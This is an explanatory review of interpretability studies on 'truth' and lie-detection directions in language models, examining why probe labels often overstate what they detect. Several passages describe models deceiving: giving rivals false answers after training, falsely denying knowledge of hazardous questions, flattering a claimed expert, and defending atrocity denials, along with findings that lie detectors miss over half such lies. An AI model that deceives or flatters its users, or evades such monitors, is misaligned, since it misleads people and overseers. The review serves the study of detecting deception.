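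In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers also labelled over 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary correctly. This is good evidence that the direction isn't specific to one topic.

True statements are usually more probable than false ones, so a probe that appears to detect truth might only detect probable text. But after "The city of Paris is not in", the country Llama rates most probable is "France", which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. The models must therefore represent something relevant to truth besides probability.

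They also tested whether changing the activations changed the model's answer. They gave the model a statement about Spanish vocabulary followed by "This statement is:", and added **θ** to the activations if the statement was false or subtracted it if the statement was true. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. The table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

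| How researchers found the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, city statements and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression, same statements | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Contrast-consistent search (needs no true/false labels), same statements | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Difference of averages, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The three methods trained on city statements classified the vocabulary statements about equally well, but their directions had very different effects. The direction for likely text, in the last row, also changed many verdicts, which makes the label "truth" harder to defend. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95) on these vocabulary statements. An intervention can therefore work even when the direction is mislabeled, if the test sentences don't separate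 the right label from the wrong one.

### Four statements in a plane

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann had already shown that an earlier truth probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed when they inserted "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement as

$$\mathbf{a} \approx \boldsymbol{\mu} + \tau\,\mathbf{t}_G + \tau p\,\mathbf{t}_P$$

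where **μ** is the average for the topic, *τ* is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction **t**_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction **t**_P does the same for affirmative statements but is reversed for negated ones.

Suppose that **μ** is zero and the two directions are the axes of a plane, each with length 1. Four statements then have these coordinates:

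| Statement | *τ* | *p* | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 1) |
| Paris is in Italy | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1) |
| Paris is not in Italy | +1 | −1 | (1, −1) |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) |

A difference-of-averages probe trained on the two affirmative statements has the direction (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2). It scores the true one 4 and the false one −4, but it scores both negated statements 0, so its scores don't separate the true negated statement from the false one. A probe trained on all four statements has the direction (2, 0), and it scores both true statements 2 and both false ones −2.

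In this example, the second coordinate tracks whether the city and the country belong together. It is 1 for both statements about Paris and France and −1 for both about Paris and Italy. Marks and Tegmark had suggested "close association" as a feature that could mislead a truth probe in this way, so we don't need a new word for it. Truth and association always occurred together in the training statements, so the affirmative probe's direction mixed the two, and calling it "truth" claimed too much.

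In Llama 3 8B, the general direction separated true statements from false ones, with or without "not", on topics the researchers had left out of training. The polarity-sensitive direction got nearly all the negated statements backwards. A classifier based on the general direction was about 94% accurate on new topics but only 75% on statements joined by "and" or "or". It also correctly classified about 95% of the model's replies in 52 short role-play scenarios, half of which gave the model a reason to lie.

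After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. So the model also has topic-specific information about truth, and the general truth direction is only part of what it represents about whether a city is in a country.

### Earlier layers and harder statements

The plane turned out to depend on which layer researchers probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards.

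In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities scored close to 0 on their negations. The relative strength of the two directions explains why. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. In the example above, this would make the second axis about twice as long as the first, placing "Paris is not in Italy" at (1, −2) and "Paris is not in France" at (−1, 2). The affirmative probe, now (2, 4), gives the true statement −6 and the false one 6. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, the two directions are about equally strong, and in later layers the general one dominates. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition in the model's processing.

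They also tried statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." On these five-city statements, a probe trained on the same kind of statement reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on a two-city version reached only 0.57. The activations therefore contain information about whether the five-city statements are true, but not mainly along the direction that works for two cities. The five-city statements are also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the gap.

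The best direction even depends on the prompt. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the best direction in much of the network was almost at right angles to the one without the question. A label that covered all this would have to be something like "truth of simple factual statements, in the later layers, when nobody has asked about it", which uses ordinary words but mostly describes the conditions of the experiment. Describing how the directions relate to each other would be more useful.

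### Fiction, ethics and flattery

"Truth" can also be too narrow a label. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The true statements included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" and, for ethics, "I told the jury the correct information", which counted as true because it describes acceptable behaviour. A probe trained on any of the five kinds worked well on the other four.

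A property that facts share with fiction and good behaviour is broader than truth about the world. "Correct or acceptable in context" might be a better label, though Ying and colleagues did not test that phrase. The ethical statements are the closest these studies come to testing opinions, but most people would agree about the conduct they describe, so they don't show how a probe would score a contested view or a matter of taste. Marks and Tegmark deliberately left out insincere opinions such as "I like that plan".

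The same probes failed on flattery. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked again after a user who claimed to be an expert suggested a different answer, and counted it as a lie if the model switched to that answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on this test, while probes trained on the flattery cases scored above 0.95. But the model might have switched because it found the expert's view convincing, in which case it wasn't lying, and a probe trained on the switches could succeed by detecting deference.

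Training one probe on all the datasets together worked well on each. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general truth directions exist alongside narrow ones, but a joint probe is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that true and false facts lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and honest and flattering answers at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction (1, 1) classifies all four correctly, although the model represents the two distinctions on separate axes.

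An intervention experiment supports this alternative. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, moving activations along most of the narrow directions raised the odds in favor of correct answers to factual questions by about 5% on average. Moving them along the general direction lowered the odds by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of narrow ones, and that only the narrow ones affect the output. If so, "truth in general" describes what the probe can detect but is too broad for what the model uses. However, the effects are small, and the test covered only factual questions.

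### When truth coincides with something else

Affirmative statements misled the early probes because truth and association always coincided in them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls such complete agreement between two possible labels "perfect aliasing". In its example, a prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and reverse for a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be detecting either.

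Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B on this game until it gave rivals the wrong bit every time. A "truth" probe trained on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. The same probe could be labeled a "required answer" probe, because the true bit is the required answer on ally trials. Scored against the required answer on rival trials, its AUROC is 0.994, so the low score for truth doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of trial recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations. However, it had about twice as many examples and may only detect a copy of the bit from the prompt, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

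Retraining the probe can also make a model seem to have changed. Jayabahu tried different system prompts on a Llama model without changing its weights. Under one prompt, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 on rival trials and an older probe scored 0.986 on the same trials, although both scored perfectly on ally trials. The apparent loss of the truth representation was an artifact of how the new probe fitted its data.

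Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three sets of counterexamples, each separating truth from something that usually accompanies it. In the first, earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, making a false answer more likely than a true one. In the second, the model plays a character who privately believes a falsehood, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't have to state it. In the third, the model must put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)", which is true but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is false but follows it.

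Each of the eight existing probes they tested failed on at least one set. Many had learned to detect likely answers or obedience to instructions, so it was an overstatement to say they detected "truth". A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with an instruction, passed all three tests. Better training data can therefore fix some of the errors without a more complicated probe. The new probe could still be detecting a fourth property that nobody has thought to separate from truth.

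### Role-play and long conversations

A probe that works at the start of a conversation can stop working later. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used yes-or-no questions to find a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B. When they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples, false answers scored higher than true ones along that direction. They then trained a more robust version on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt.

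Even this version reversed for some questions during longer conversations. In one conversation, the model gradually began to describe the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god. The direction then ranked false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, but still ranked answers to general science questions correctly. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions also fell, from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general questions was still 95%.

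Replaying a scripted conversation that the model hadn't written also produced the effect. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. If so, the label "true according to the current speaker" would predict the direction's behaviour better than "true", and it is almost as short. But the researchers tested only a few conversations, and the smallest Gemma model they tried showed little change.

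Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much smaller changes. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and scored claims that people believed at the time but that are now known to be false. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training the model on 300 in-character answers raised these claims' scores by only 0.05. When challenged, the trained model defended the claims 14% of the time.

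By contrast, the probe's score for false statements praising or denying historical atrocities rose by 0.28 in a model with emergent misalignment, a condition in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model broadly harmful. That model defended false claims 56% of the time. So two models can both assert falsehoods and have very different probe scores, and in this comparison the difference in scores matched a difference in how firmly the models defended their claims.

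The outdated claims scored 0.43 after the in-character training, which implies about 0.38 before it, well above the average falsehood. The probe may partly reflect how often people have asserted something, or how plausible it sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe might track coherence or likelihood.

The two studies are hard to compare because they used different models, probes and texts. A long conversation may also establish a role more strongly than a system prompt does. It isn't yet clear how much of the reversal in Gemma comes from the model and how much from the particular direction the researchers fitted.

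### Lies in the same words as honest answers

Lie detection results on newer and larger models are mixed. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested four detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models when a prompt had asked for the lies. They transferred poorly to models that had learned to lie through training, the case that matters more to an investigator.

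*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines one reason a detector can seem to work. In one dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can in fact answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were such denials. A rule that only checks whether a reply denies knowledge has an AUROC of 0.916 on this dataset without reading any activations.

To remove this clue, the researchers kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. They then tested directions derived from role-play, which they computed by subtracting the average activation of honest characters from that of deceptive ones. On Llama and Qwen, none of the three main directions performed above the range of 1,000 random directions. For these replies, "deception" was too strong a label because the directions mostly responded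 to the wording of a denial.

Al Zami and colleagues found another direction by comparing questions that the model could answer with questions that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. "The model knows the answer" would be a more accurate label than "lie". But the two sets of questions also differ in topic and form, so even that label may be too strong. When the researchers set thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they checked caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

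### Truth or belief

Many of these studies describe what a model "believes", which goes beyond claiming that it represents truth. If a model consistently named Sydney as the capital of Australia, a truth direction should give "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a low score and a belief direction should give it a high one. Most truth datasets can't separate the two because researchers choose facts that the model knows. Von Klinski and colleagues, for instance, discarded questions that the model normally gets wrong. That is sensible for testing whether a probe can recover known facts, but it makes truth and belief coincide in the data.

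Marks and Tegmark concede, crediting Levinstein and Herrmann, that simple, uncontroversial facts are also commonly believed and easy to verify. A direction found from such facts could therefore represent truth, common belief or ease of verification. Distinguishing these would require contested truths and popular misconceptions rather than more facts of the same kind.

Some researchers define belief by behaviour instead. Von Klinski and colleagues use "default belief" for what the ordinary assistant consistently states when it has no incentive to lie. This gives a probe something definite to predict, but by definition it counts the assistant's view and excludes a role-played character's. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand, without claiming that the model literally has beliefs. Their usage is in the spirit of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats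 a system as if it had beliefs when that helps predict what it does.

An investigation needs an explicit definition of "belief", because "the model believed this" can decide whether an episode counts as a lie. Calling a direction a "belief" would be more justified if it tracked the model's mistakes as well as its knowledge, stayed stable when only the model's role changed, and influenced what the model did next. None of these studies shows all three for a single direction. Jayabahu claims only that the true bit can be decoded from the activations, which is as much as that evidence supports.

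### Matching results to explanations

Some results for truth could have more than one cause. According to Goodfire's essay on neural geometry, a truthfulness direction will steer a model reliably only if the underlying geometry is linear. But failure to steer doesn't show that truth lies on a curve, since a probe fails on the four statements about Paris, which vary along two straight axes. Two tools can also find different directions that work about equally well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports this for 36 behaviours, with directions derived from different prompts.

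The table applies to labels in general. As before, the remainder is whatever a label doesn't predict.

| Test | Results that favour an explanation | Results that leave the matter undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Longer description | If it predicts the remainder, the label was too short. If people can learn the pattern from examples but can't describe it to others, they may have no word for it. | If no description helps, there may be no pattern, or nobody has found the right words. |
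| Hard counterexamples | If the unit follows a rival property when the two conflict, such as obedience instead of truth, the label claims too much. | If the unit passes, it may still follow a rival that nobody has tested. |
| Variation within the label's own class | If cases that all fit the label differ in an orderly way, as true affirmative and true negated statements do, the label is too short or the unit is a fragment. | If the differences follow no known pattern, they may be noise or an unnamed concept. |
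| Intervention on the remainder | If changing the remainder alters related outputs in a predictable way, the model uses something that the label omits, so the label is too short or the unit is a fragment. | If nothing changes, the remainder may be a tool artifact, or other parts of the model may compensate. |
| Null model | If random directions or a network with random weights give equally good results, the finding is probably a tool artifact. | If the real model does better, it has learned something, but the label may still be wrong. |
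| Agreement between tools | If tools find the same subspace but divide it differently, single directions are fragments. If the finding appears with only one tool, an artifact is more likely. | If all the tools agree, they may share training data in which two properties coincide. |
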